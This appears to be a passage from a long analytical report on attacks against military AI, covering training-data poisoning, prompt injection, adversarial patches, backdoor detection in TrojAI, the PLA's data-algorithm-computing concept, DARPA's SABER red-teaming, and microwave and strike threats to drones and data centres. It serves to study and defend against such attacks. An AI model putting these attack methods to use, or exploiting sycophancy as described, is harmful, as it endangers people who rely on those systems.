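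Filters help most against known sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model for European languages whose training data excluded the whole Pravda network by web address. Filtering documents one at a time protects less. If a filter caught 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 2,500 to get 250 through, and the Pravda network publishes more than 2,500 in a day.

Filtering a model's training data does not protect it from false or hostile text it reads while in use. An intelligence service cannot exclude enemy websites as a chatbot company can, because it has to read them, and a military hacking agent has to read whatever the target network sends back. Against a closed model, deception at this stage seems much more likely to work than poisoning the pretraining data. However, the model's owner can retrain it to resist known prompt injections, which a criminal renting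 a commercial model cannot easily do.

The damage from an injection depends on what the model may do without a person's approval. A model that only summarises documents can produce a misleading summary, which a second analyst with the originals can correct. If the model can also send a drone to look at a location or pass a target to a gun battery, an injection could have effects that nobody can undo.

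## Microwave weapons and attacks on data centres

An attack on hardware works regardless of what the enemy's model has learned, unlike planted text and painted patterns, which work only if the model responds to them. No model can run on a disabled chip or in a building without electricity. Attacking a circuit board in a small drone requires very different weapons from attacking a data centre full of processors.

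In an article for C4ISRNET, Chuck de Caro recommends attacking both AI systems and data centres. He says that microwave weapons "can burn out AI systems at a range of about three miles", and that data centres are vulnerable through their pumps, generators and fuel. The public evidence does not support his claim about microwave weapons, but the 2026 war in the Gulf partly supports his claim about data centres.

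### How microwaves get into a circuit

A high-power microwave weapon transmits intense bursts of radio energy. Metal in the beam acts as an antenna, as the chaff strips did over Hamburg. In a drone, this metal includes the motor cables and the copper tracks on the circuit boards. Leonidas, one such weapon made by the American company Epirus, transmits in the L-band, where wavelengths run from 15 to 30 centimetres. A wire picks up the signal especially well if it is half a wavelength long, which in this band is 7.5 to 15 centimetres, a common length for wires in a small drone. Energy also enters through the drone's own antennas and through gaps in its casing.

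The microwave burst drives unwanted currents through the electronics. Digital chips represent ones and zeros as different voltages, so a small disturbance can flip some of them and crash the program, while a large one can destroy the chip. ASME's *High-Powered Microwaves Knock Drones from the Sky* describes the same range of effects, from jamming to physical destruction.

Leonidas works towards the lower end of that range. THOR, an earlier American weapon, overloads a drone's components. Andy Lowery, the head of Epirus, says in TWZ's *Army Puts $43M Bet On Next Gen Leonidas High Power Microwave* that traditional microwave weapons fire pulses of about 10 nanoseconds, while a Leonidas pulse lasts up to a millisecond and disrupts the drone's electronics until they shut down. He compares this to a thousand ticks of a computer's clock, but a one-gigahertz processor would tick a million times in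 a millisecond.

"Burn out" is therefore a poor description of what Leonidas does. A drone crashes whether or not its electronics burn out, but a computer on the ground might restart if its electronics survive.

### Why range is the limit

The energy that reaches the target depends on the power density, which is the power passing through each square metre:

S = P × G ÷ (4πR²)

*P* is the transmitted power and *R* is the distance. *G* is the antenna gain, which measures how many times stronger the beam is than if the antenna radiated equally in all directions. The term 4πR² is the surface area of a sphere around the weapon, over which the energy spreads. Suppose a weapon transmits one megawatt with a gain of 1,000:

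| Distance | Power density (watts per square metre) | Share of the value at 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 884 | 1 |
| 1,000 m | 80 | 1/11 |
| 2,000 m | 20 | 1/44 |
| 4,800 m (three miles) | 3.5 | 1/256 |

The voltage in a drone's wires falls more slowly with distance than the power density does, because it varies with the square root of the power density. At three miles, the voltage is a sixteenth of what it is at 300 metres.

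According to TWZ, the U.S. Army wants Leonidas for the innermost layer of its air defences, which extends about a kilometre. Epirus expects the second generation to reach 2.5 times as far as the first. Militarnyi's *Leonidas* cites the maker's range for the new version as up to two kilometres, and The Jerusalem Post describes a "sweet spot" at about the same distance. Three miles is more than twice as far, and the power density there would be about a sixth of that at two kilometres.

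Epirus' 2.5-fold increase in range is hard to explain from the published details. The new version has 30% more power, which would extend the range by only 14% (√1.3 ≈ 1.14). The rest would have to come from a tighter beam or from pulses that disrupt electronics at lower intensity. It also transmits in every polarisation, which should help, since a wire responds mainly to waves whose electric field runs along it.

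A larger Leonidas could probably reach three miles (4.8 kilometres). The weapon combines about 150 amplifier modules whose waves reinforce each other in the chosen direction. Doubling the number of modules doubles both the power and the gain, so *P* × *G* rises fourfold and the range doubles. Extending the range from 2 to 4.8 kilometres would therefore take about 360 modules. Lowery says the weapon costs $10 million to $20 million and the modules account for 65% of that, so the larger version would cost nearly twice as much. He has described a version with 625 modules and about three times the range of the second generation, but called it "all theoretical".

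Another solution is to carry the weapon closer to the target. At 50 metres, a transmitter needs only 1/1,600 of the power it would need at two kilometres. Lockheed Martin says its Morfius X-Rotor, a reusable drone that carries a microwave weapon, can disable 50 drones in a flight (Udinmwen, 2026, *New Morfius microwave drone promises to crush massive UAV swarms*). As early as 2011, the U.S. Air Force funded CHAMP, a project to put a microwave weapon in a cruise missile, according to Scientific American.

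Metal shielding that lets through 1% of the energy cuts a microwave weapon's effective range to a tenth, for example from two kilometres to 200 metres. Lowery claims that the right pulses can penetrate hardened drones, but Epirus has not published measurements to support this. Shielding also adds weight and cost, which makes it unattractive for cheap drones. A drone that guides itself can do without a radio antenna, which removes one route for microwaves into its circuits.

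### What the tests show

The best-documented test took place on 26 August 2025 at Camp Atterbury in Indiana. Epirus (2025) says a first-generation Leonidas disabled all 61 drones flown against it, including 49 with a single pulse. In another part of the demonstration, a spectator chose one of two drones flying close together, and Leonidas brought down only that one. Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), the only account by an outside news organisation, confirms that all 49 went down at once.

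The 61 drones are weaker evidence than they seem, because Leonidas engaged most of them together. Epirus describes about seven separate engagements, and seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%. Epirus didn't publish the distances, but says it held the event "within site range restrictions" and arranged it for spectators. The test therefore provides no evidence of performance at two kilometres, let alone three miles.

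In June 2026, a US Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a swarm at White Sands, New Mexico, according to Scoles in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*. The British Army had hit several drones at once with a radio-wave weapon in a trial the year before, according to a government statement cited by Ruitenberg (2025) in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*.

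Two other tests involved drones that jammers cannot stop. Defence Industry Europe's *Epirus tests high-power microwave system against fibre-optic guided drones* describes a Leonidas trial at an American government site. In November 2026, *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously* (Morales, 2026) credited the Turkish company Aselsan with the largest number so far, 51 jam-proof drones disabled at once. Aselsan's weapon generates microwaves with vacuum tubes, whereas Leonidas uses semiconductors.

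These results suggest that microwaves can stop drones in the last part of their flight, where jamming falls short. A self-guiding drone's electronics still have to pass through the beam. At 20 metres a second, the drone would take 50 seconds to cross the last kilometre, and Lowery says a typical engagement with one drone takes about four seconds.

None of this evidence comes from combat. The Army sent four first-generation prototypes to the Middle East in 2024 and later to the Indo-Pacific, but TWZ reports only that the Army was pleased with them. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon chose Leonidas and three lasers for a trial at American bases. Soldiers will operate the weapons for a year, and the Pentagon will record their performance and cost. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the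 programme, has said he is sceptical of comparisons based only on the cost per shot.

Firing also reveals the weapon's position. Lowery said a receiver in St Petersburg could detect a Leonidas transmitting in Kyiv, and admitted to "a lot of concerns" about this. The Army may have to fire briefly and then move, although the weapon needs 15 to 20 minutes to set up.

### Gyrotrons

De Caro suggests that a gyrotron could reach further. A gyrotron is a vacuum tube in which electrons spiral around the lines of a strong magnetic field and give off microwaves. The frequency of the microwaves rises by about 28 gigahertz per tesla of field strength. Physicists use gyrotrons to heat plasma in fusion experiments. An American weapon, the Active Denial System, also uses one, but it heats people's skin to drive them away and was not designed to damage electronics.

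The argument for longer range is based on the gyrotron's shorter wavelength. For an antenna of a given size, gain increases with the square of the frequency. With the same antenna and equal power, a 95-gigahertz gyrotron would therefore have about 4,000 times the gain and power density of a 1.5-gigahertz weapon. But air, and especially rain, absorbs more of the energy at 95 gigahertz, and ordinary wiring picks it up less efficiently. The gyrotron would also need a magnetic field of 3.4 tesla, which usually requires a superconducting magnet and cooling equipment.

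The C4ISRNET article says that a gyrotron could "theoretically" disable a specific chip. A 95-gigahertz beam from an antenna one metre wide would be about 15 metres across at three miles, too wide to hit only that chip. The gyrotron would therefore need a pulse that affected one type of chip more than others, and there is no public test of such a pulse. Physics Today's *The new laser weapons* names a different tube, the relativistic magnetron, as the most mature source of high-power microwaves, with outputs of five gigawatts. It adds that many details of microwave weapons are classified, so secret devices may exceed the ranges above.

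### What a data centre depends on

A data centre needs electricity, cooling and communications links. Nearly all the electricity its processors use turns into heat. In a hall with 10 megawatts of equipment and 10,000 cubic metres of air, the air would warm by about 0.8°C a second if the cooling failed and the air absorbed all the heat. The walls and equipment would slow this considerably, but the operators would still have to shut the processors down within minutes.

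Much of a data centre's cooling and power equipment stands outdoors. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites experts who point to chillers and diesel generators as parts that an attacker could disable without hitting the servers. Network links are vulnerable over much greater distances. Seventeen submarine cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. A data centre that loses its links may keep running but be useless to a headquarters elsewhere.

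Chinese military writers list computing power as a separate target. But experts consulted for Kunertova's (2026) *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* considered it less vulnerable than the data, algorithms and users that military AI also depends on. A single data centre is easy to damage, but a large military can draw on many.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Banks, payment services and delivery apps in the region stopped working.

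| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two AWS sites in the Emirates and damage one in Bahrain |
| 11 March | A missile, apparently American or Israeli, hits a state bank's data centre in Tehran |
| 24 March | AWS has confirmed a second disruption in Bahrain, after drone activity nearby |
| 1 April | Another drone reportedly hits an AWS site in Bahrain |
| 2 April | Iran claims a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai |
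| 15 September | AWS gives up on recovering some of the data |

Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports the second disruption in Bahrain, and the Georgia Tech article covers most of the other events up to April. The Bahrain region went completely offline in April. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. AWS was still working on the other two zones.

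AWS divides each region into zones so that one can take over if another fails. This protects well against accidents. If each of three zones independently had a 1% chance of failing in a given week, the chance of losing two or more would be about 0.03%. But an enemy can attack two zones in the same morning, so their failures are no longer independent. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes took out two of the three Emirati zones at once, which defeated the standard backup plans.

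There is no public evidence that the strikes affected military operations. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. The American armed forces use AWS and, according to news reports, used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, during the campaign against Iran. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorises an exception.

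RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the data centres it hit held American or Israeli military workloads, and suggests economic damage and deterrence as other motives. The Georgia Tech article gives a simpler explanation, that Iran chose the data centres because they were large and had no air defences of their own.

### Why the model may survive

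Copying a model is easier than rebuilding a data centre. A model with 13 billion weights, for example, takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a memory card. If its owner keeps a copy in another country, the model survives a strike that destroys the machines. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most AWS customers had resumed work in other regions by September.

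The copy still needs processors, which are scarce. An AWS partner quoted by Haranas said that people don't realise how little spare capacity there is for running AI models. A military might lose only minutes if it has reserved machines elsewhere, but much more time if it has to find them during a war. Training is harder to move than everyday use because it needs many processors at once.

Losing a data centre does not immediately affect a drone that runs its model on board. Armed forces have other reasons to put models on weapons, such as avoiding the delay of sending data to a distant computer and back. A command system such as the Pentagon's Maven, which runs on AWS, is more exposed, though its operators can move it between regions.

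Copies of the data also make a strike harder to justify legally. A data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage. According to Just Security's analysis, that advantage may be minimal if the military data also exists elsewhere, and the attacker has to weigh it against the harm to civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to civilian servers in the same building. An attacker also has to establish a data centre's role before striking it, so the analysis rejects the explanation in Iranian media that Iran struck the data centres to find out what role they played.

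### Whether destroying hardware requires a theory of AI

A sceptic of a separate counter-AI doctrine could accept everything above and conclude that none of it concerns AI. A spokesman for Epirus told Seapower (2026) that Leonidas "targets anything with electronics" that is vulnerable to a microwave pulse, so it would bring down a drone without AI just as readily. American doctrine already treats directed energy as electronic attack, and air forces bombed power stations long before data centres existed. Kunertova similarly argues that military AI has no new kinds of vulnerability, although interference with it may have larger consequences.

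This objection seems right for the weapons themselves. The crew of a Leonidas needs to know the range and how well the drone is shielded, but not what its model learned.

A planner who wants to stop an AI system by bombing a data centre has to know whether engineers train the model there or only run it, where other copies are kept, and whether the weapons carry their own. Air planners have long asked similar questions about factories and fuel, so good intelligence officers might manage without a new doctrine. But some effects are easy to miss without understanding how models learn. For example, destroying the computers on which an enemy retrains its drones could keep the drones from learning to recognise a new camouflage pattern, so that cheap paint stays useful for much longer, even though the attack would not stop drones already in the air.

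## China's plan to attack data, algorithms and computing power

China has published a more complete concept for attacking an enemy's AI than any other major military. In May 2025 PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divided the task into attacks on the data an AI system takes in, the algorithms that process the data, and the computing power that runs them. The concept covers most of the attacks described so far, from altered vehicle signatures to strikes on data centres. The main account in English is Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, by Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham (November 2025).

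### From a list of strengths to a list of targets

Chinese writers first discussed data, algorithms and computing power as strengths that the PLA should build for itself. In February, an essay in PLA Daily (2020) contrasted digital-age warfare, which has "people in the loop", with a future kind that would have "data in the loop" and in which the two sides would compete first for control of the data. In May, another article in PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data were still vulnerable to "poisonous data", and that armies routinely try to break into and sabotage each other's systems. Because an enemy's AI also depends on data, algorithms and computing power, Chinese writers could easily go on to treat them as targets.

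The concept also fits an older Chinese theory of war, "system destruction", which aims to paralyse an enemy by striking critical points such as sensors, communications networks and command systems. AI that connects sensors to weapons is another such point. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Pentagon thinks system destruction is probably the main theory behind China's way of war.

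American plans for drones and AI give the PLA a strong motive to attack adversary AI systems. Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist quoted in Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), described two "wake-up calls": the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" proposal to fill the waters around Taiwan with drones. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found military researchers who feared that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles.

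### Data and algorithms

Attacks on data give the enemy's AI false or useless material. Some corrupt the examples a model learns from, and others change what its sensors pick up. The second kind uses coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another type, or even the vibration of that type's engine. PLA Daily groups these methods together, but corrupted examples have to be in place before training, perhaps months before a battle, while a false heat signature affects a model already in use, and only while the emitter is running.

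Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in the model itself. The methods include specially crafted inputs, logic tricks and interference with an AI's "reward" signals, which may lead it into fruitless searches. A reward is a number that a training program gives a model for a good result, so that the model learns to repeat what produced it. Most models stop learning before they are used, so there is normally no live reward to interfere with. Interference makes more sense against a system that plans by estimating the reward of each possible move. For example, a search drone that estimates a high reward near fresh vehicle tracks might use up its battery following tracks that lead nowhere.

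Other PLA analysts advise planners to test how enemy algorithms reach decisions, then manoeuvre in ways that depart from the patterns those algorithms have learned. The testing is probably the hardest part, because an enemy can keep its wartime model secret until a war begins, much as American forces do with some radar and radio settings, known as "wartime reserve modes".

Attacks on data are also hard to separate from attacks on algorithms. An adversarial patch counts as an attack on algorithms because it is a crafted input, but it reaches the model through the camera, as a deceptive coating does.

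### Hard and soft kills

PLA Daily divides attacks on computing power into "hard-kill" and "soft-kill" methods. Hard-kill methods are physical and cyber strikes on data centres and communications links. Soft-kill methods flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up the enemy's computers and slow its decisions.

Tracking software shows how false signals can use up computing power. The software has to work out which new sensor reading belongs to which known object. If it compares every reading with every object, 100 of each require 10,000 comparisons. Add 900 false objects, each producing a reading, and the number becomes

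1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000

or 100 times as many. Real trackers compare only readings and objects that are close together, which reduces the load considerably. An image detector is harder to overload, because it does almost the same arithmetic on an empty field as on a crowded one. Saturation should therefore work better against a command system that merges many sensors than against a drone with one camera.

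Chinese writers use "hard kill" and "soft kill" inconsistently, which suggests that the PLA's doctrine is probably not settled. PLA Daily classes a cyber strike on a data centre as a hard kill, but a Chinese text on air warfare quoted in The Washington Times (2026) lists "virus infections" as soft kills, along with deep fakes and "algorithmic fog". A 2024 study by PLA researchers, which Defense One cites, extends "soft kill" to data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks.

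The May 2025 article recommended attacking data, algorithms and computing power at the same time, as the most reliable way to "break intelligence". This makes technical sense because each attack can keep the enemy from repairing the damage done by another. Destroying the training computers can keep an enemy from retraining its model on a new camouflage pattern, and polluted pictures of the pattern could spoil the retraining even if the computers survive. But a combined attack requires intelligence on all three targets and close coordination between units that may never have worked together.

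### Old methods under a new heading

Much of the concept would be familiar to a specialist in electronic warfare, cyber operations or deception.

| Method | Closest existing activity | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Missile strike on a data centre | Bombing | Nothing |
| Cyber strike on a data centre or its links | Cyber operations | Nothing |
| Disrupting the signals that guide a swarm | Electronic warfare | Nothing |
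| Noise to overload computers | Electronic warfare | The target is processing time |
| Imitating another vehicle's signature | Deception and electronic warfare | The signature has to fool a model |
| Unexpected manoeuvres | Deception | They exploit gaps in training data |
| Corrupted training examples | Cyber operations, if they need a break-in | They change what a model learns |
| Crafted inputs | None clearly | They exploit learned associations |

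Even overloading computers has a precedent in Window, the foil strips that overloaded German radar operators in 1943. Chinese publications also class some of the same methods as electronic warfare. A January 2026 People's Daily article, summarised by Chinascope, recommends AI-generated decoys, frequency hopping and backup communications links against AI-powered electronic warfare.

The last three rows come closest to counter-AI in the strict sense, because the attacker has to know or guess what a model has learned. PLA Daily's other contribution is to treat the enemy's AI as a set of targets and assign someone to attack each one, so a planner who has arranged the jamming still has to consider how to attack the training data.

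### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

During a night exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force fired on the Red Force's artillery and seemed to destroy it in waves. As Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander later said he had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had selected the decoys as targets, and Blue gave away its own positions by firing at them.

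A decoy that exposes the shooter does more damage than one that only wastes a shell. Suppose each Blue salvo at a real gun has a 50% chance of destroying it, and every salvo carries a 25% risk that the enemy will find and destroy the gun that fired. Without decoys, Blue destroys two guns for each one it loses (0.5 ÷ 0.25). If 80% of the targets are decoys, only a fifth of Blue's salvos are aimed at real guns, and it destroys 0.4 guns for each one it loses. Blue would then do better to hold fire until it could tell real guns from decoys.

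The exercise is weak evidence that Red deceived an AI system in particular. Defense One does not give the date, the number of decoys or the share of Blue's fire they drew. Armies used dummy guns long before AI, and good decoys might have fooled human analysts as well. A second run with people choosing Blue's targets would have shown how much the AI contributed to the mistake. The PLA also has an interest in publicising a clever success, and controllers rather than live fire decided which guns counted as destroyed.

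Other Chinese training and research deals with protection against deception, which falls outside counter-AI as defined here. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 study proposed a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. More recently, Chinese researchers reported that flares failed to fool an AI model that recognises the heat of American stealth fighters, according to TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35*. The model's reported accuracy of over 90% comes from laboratory tests, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform in combat.

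### Training officers to overrule their own AI

In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could come to depend on AI and amplify the biases in its training data. It called for simulations that include deception, and for war games in which officers practise spotting and overriding bad AI advice. Later commentary proposed recording when officers overrule a wrong algorithm and having them explain why.

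This advice is consistent with the PLA's public position on human control. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports on an article from New Year's Eve 2024 that said AI must remain a "tool guided by human judgment". Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* describes another article, which warned of AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to agree with their users even when they are plainly wrong. An enemy could exploit this tendency by supplying false evidence for something the commander already believes.

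Teaching officers to be generally suspicious of AI would not help much. Suppose an officer rejects 80% of the AI's bad advice but also 20% of its good advice. If 10% of the advice is bad, the officer stops a mistake in 8% of cases and rejects good advice in 18%. If enemy deception raises the share of bad advice to 50%, those figures become 40% and 10%. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this level of suspicion helps only when more than a fifth of the advice is bad. Officers therefore have to recognise signs that the enemy is deceiving the system, which is a good reason to include deception in the war games.

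The PLA may find it especially difficult to notice when its AI is wrong. Its leaders value AI for decision-making because most of their personnel have no battlefield experience, as CSET's Sam Bresnick explains in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). But officers who rely on the software to make up for inexperience are also less able to recognize its errors. Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) finds that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut, which may hide deeper problems in training and campaign planning. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep its promise to leave commanders in charge.

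### What Chinese companies sell

Chinese companies sell equipment for several parts of the concept. Huaqin Technology offers camouflage that hides a vehicle's radar, infrared and visual signatures. Yangzhou Spark sells stealth coatings, smoke generators and devices that simulate signatures. JX Gauss makes full-size inflatable copies of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. These parts partly address General Allvin's objection to plain inflatables, though they do not imitate a radar's emissions.

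Chengdu M&S Electronics lists electronic warfare equipment that generates false targets and plays back hostile radar signals. Balu Electronics sells simulators of communications jamming. These products could create the kind of clutter that PLA Daily describes, but they can also be used against radars and radios without AI.

The software products are more closely connected with AI. Tencent Cloud runs a red team for large models and sells tools that block prompt injection and tainted data. Qi'anxin's tools simulate attacks on a model and monitor its inputs and outputs for tampering. RealAI's RealSafe automatically generates inputs that might fool a model and measures how well the model resists them. The companies market these products as defence, but Defense One points out that they also build skill in attacking an opponent's algorithms. However, as with adversarial camouflage, inputs that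 fool one model may not work on an enemy's.

A company's catalogue does not show that the PLA has bought a product or that the product deceives a military AI system. Nets, smoke and reflectors would have buyers even without a theory of counter-AI.

### How far the PLA has got

PLA Daily is one of the main ways the PLA communicates with its own forces, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND. The May 2025 article is therefore decent evidence of what the leadership wants officers to think about, but it is not doctrine. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) notes that, as of mid-2024, the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for AI-enabled warfare.

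Journal studies have similar limits. Wang and colleagues analysed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and caution that such work may not represent what PLA units do. Bresnick focused on 59 articles about obstacles to military AI, only 20 of which had authors from the PLA or its academies. Even those authors may not know about secret programmes, and censorship may have removed the frankest criticism. An earlier CSET paper called high-level plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice".

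Procurement records are stronger evidence of the PLA's intentions than statements alone. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None of the requests was for a major weapon. The main findings concern AI for sensing, targeting and command. They do not show that the PLA is buying a complete counter-AI arsenal, but classified purchases would not appear in these records.

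The PLA is probably practising with decoys and thinking seriously about attacks on learned models, but nothing public shows that it has fooled a foreign military's model or poisoned the model's training data. A good decoy does cost far less than catching up in AI, though. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a study from Taiwan's defence institute, Chai and Hsieh (2024) judged that China could not soon reverse its lag behind the United States in military AI, but could compensate by concentrating on particular fields.

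### China's own AI as a target

The PLA's own AI also depends on data, algorithms and computing power. Its researchers worry about scarce data, weak algorithms, backdoors and commanders who understand too little about AI, according to Wang and colleagues. They also warn of "information cocoons", a new source of error in decisions. Bresnick found concern that testing is not robust enough, which would make a planted weakness harder to find before the enemy used it.

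Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for decision-support systems that would crawl the web, analyse news and social media, and predict unrest and political tension. A foreign government could try to mislead such a system by publishing material online for it to read, without hacking into it.

The PLA has also used the commercial models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber exercises and explored running them on isolated networks, according to a US congressional report covered in ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an agency story edited with AI. As with Llama and ChatGLM, an opponent can download versions of these models and test attacks on them, even if it can't reach the PLA's own copies.

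CSET recommends that the United States invest in deception and "counter sensing" against Chinese surveillance. Chang goes further in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, and calls for polluting the PLA's data and using tactical decoys to defeat its AI. Chang particularly worries that Chinese decision systems can fill gaps in incomplete information and so work out where Taiwan has hidden its forces.

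## DARPA's tests of combined attacks on military AI

The American Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to measure how well attacks like those in PLA Daily's concept work outside a laboratory. It announced the plan in a March 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. Under SABER, a red team uses printed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare against American self-driving vehicles and drones in field exercises. The Pentagon has long used red teams to test its equipment against ordinary hackers, but before SABER it had no equivalent for AI.

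DARPA uses SABER to look for weaknesses in American equipment, but the tools could also be used against an enemy's. In its answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA welcomes ways of attacking an opponent's AI-enabled drones and lists U.S. Cyber Command among the organisations it wants to take over the results.

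Researchers have known since 2014 that they can manipulate a model by controlling its input. But according to DARPA's *SABER* programme web page, nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". Most experimenters start with a copy of the model and full control over its input. On a battlefield, the attacker first has to get hold of the model or reach its sensors, while the camera and the target move and the light changes. Some newer work still stops short of battlefield conditions. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), for example, fools radar target recognition by slightly warping the radar image, but leaves for future research whether anyone could do this physically.

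Those skipped steps can matter a great deal. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into a network, a 60% chance of then finding the model's weights there, and an 80% chance that a pattern designed from those weights works in the field. The whole attack succeeds

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%

of the time, whereas an experiment that started from the weights would report 80%. DARPA calls such a sequence an "AI kill chain". Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who runs SABER, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to do real harm.

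### GARD and TrojAI

SABER follows two American programmes that worked on defence. DARPA started GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) because existing defences protected models only against attacks their designers had chosen in advance (DARPA, 2019). GARD researchers produced software for testing defences repeatedly under the same conditions, and a collection of images of physical adversarial patches. Other researchers can get both through DARPA's *GARD* page.

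DARPA had passed some of these tools to the Pentagon's AI office by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). In that article, DARPA official Matt Turek said that AI systems have every weakness of ordinary software and some of their own, such as mistaking a tank with a sticker on it for a school bus. SABER concentrates on the weaknesses specific to AI.

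IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. Buyers often can't see the data a model learned from, so they have to inspect the model itself. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe weight analysis as one of two main methods. It looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has other models for comparison.

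Trigger inversion uses the model's behaviour to search for a small change that makes many different inputs produce the same wrong answer. Any such change may be the attacker's trigger. This method takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful in TrojAI's competitions. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, so inspection is more promising for the smaller models on drones.

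### Which attacks count

DARPA drew the clearest official distinction so far between counter-AI and electronic warfare in a slide presentation for bidders, Bastian's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The presentation includes a grid that classifies attacks by means and effect. The examples for altered weights and steering below come from DARPA, and the other two are illustrations.

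| Means of attack | Cyber or electronic effect | AI effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber or electronic warfare | Out of scope: hacking a vehicle's steering directly | In scope: hacking the model's weights so that the vehicle steers wrongly |
| AI | Out of scope: using AI to find a flaw in a radio network | In scope: computing a pattern that fools the vehicle's camera software |

DARPA defines an AI effect as one that lets the attacker manipulate the output of an AI-enabled system and so degrade or stop its operation. The definition doesn't depend on the tool, so a jammer or a computer virus can be a counter-AI weapon when its user aims it at the AI. The attacks on the two hacked vehicles in the table may have the same result, but only the one that goes through the model counts as an AI effect.

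Attacks on AI are harder to distinguish from ordinary cyber attacks and electronic warfare when they target sensors. When one bidder asked whether hacking an AI-enhanced camera was simply a cyber attack, DARPA answered only that proposals should emphasise the AI-specific parts of the target. It ruled out cyber attacks on command posts but allowed tampering with the software environment a model runs in. The call for proposals also mentions electronic warfare that would "degrade base system functions", which sounds much like ordinary jamming.

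SABER covers somewhat more than counter-AI in the strict sense, because it includes corrupting the video feed between a camera and a model, which would also spoil the picture for a human operator. But DARPA limits the exercises to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or score their inputs, and leaves out language models, so the exercises will provide no direct evidence about prompt injection.

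### Eight places to attack

Bastian's slides mark eight points where the pipeline of an AI-enabled weapon can be attacked. The examples here are illustrative and involve a drone that looks for trucks.

| Point of attack | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. The environment, to poison training data | Trucks always park beside red sheets while enemy drones film them |
| 2. The sensors | A bright light shines into the camera |
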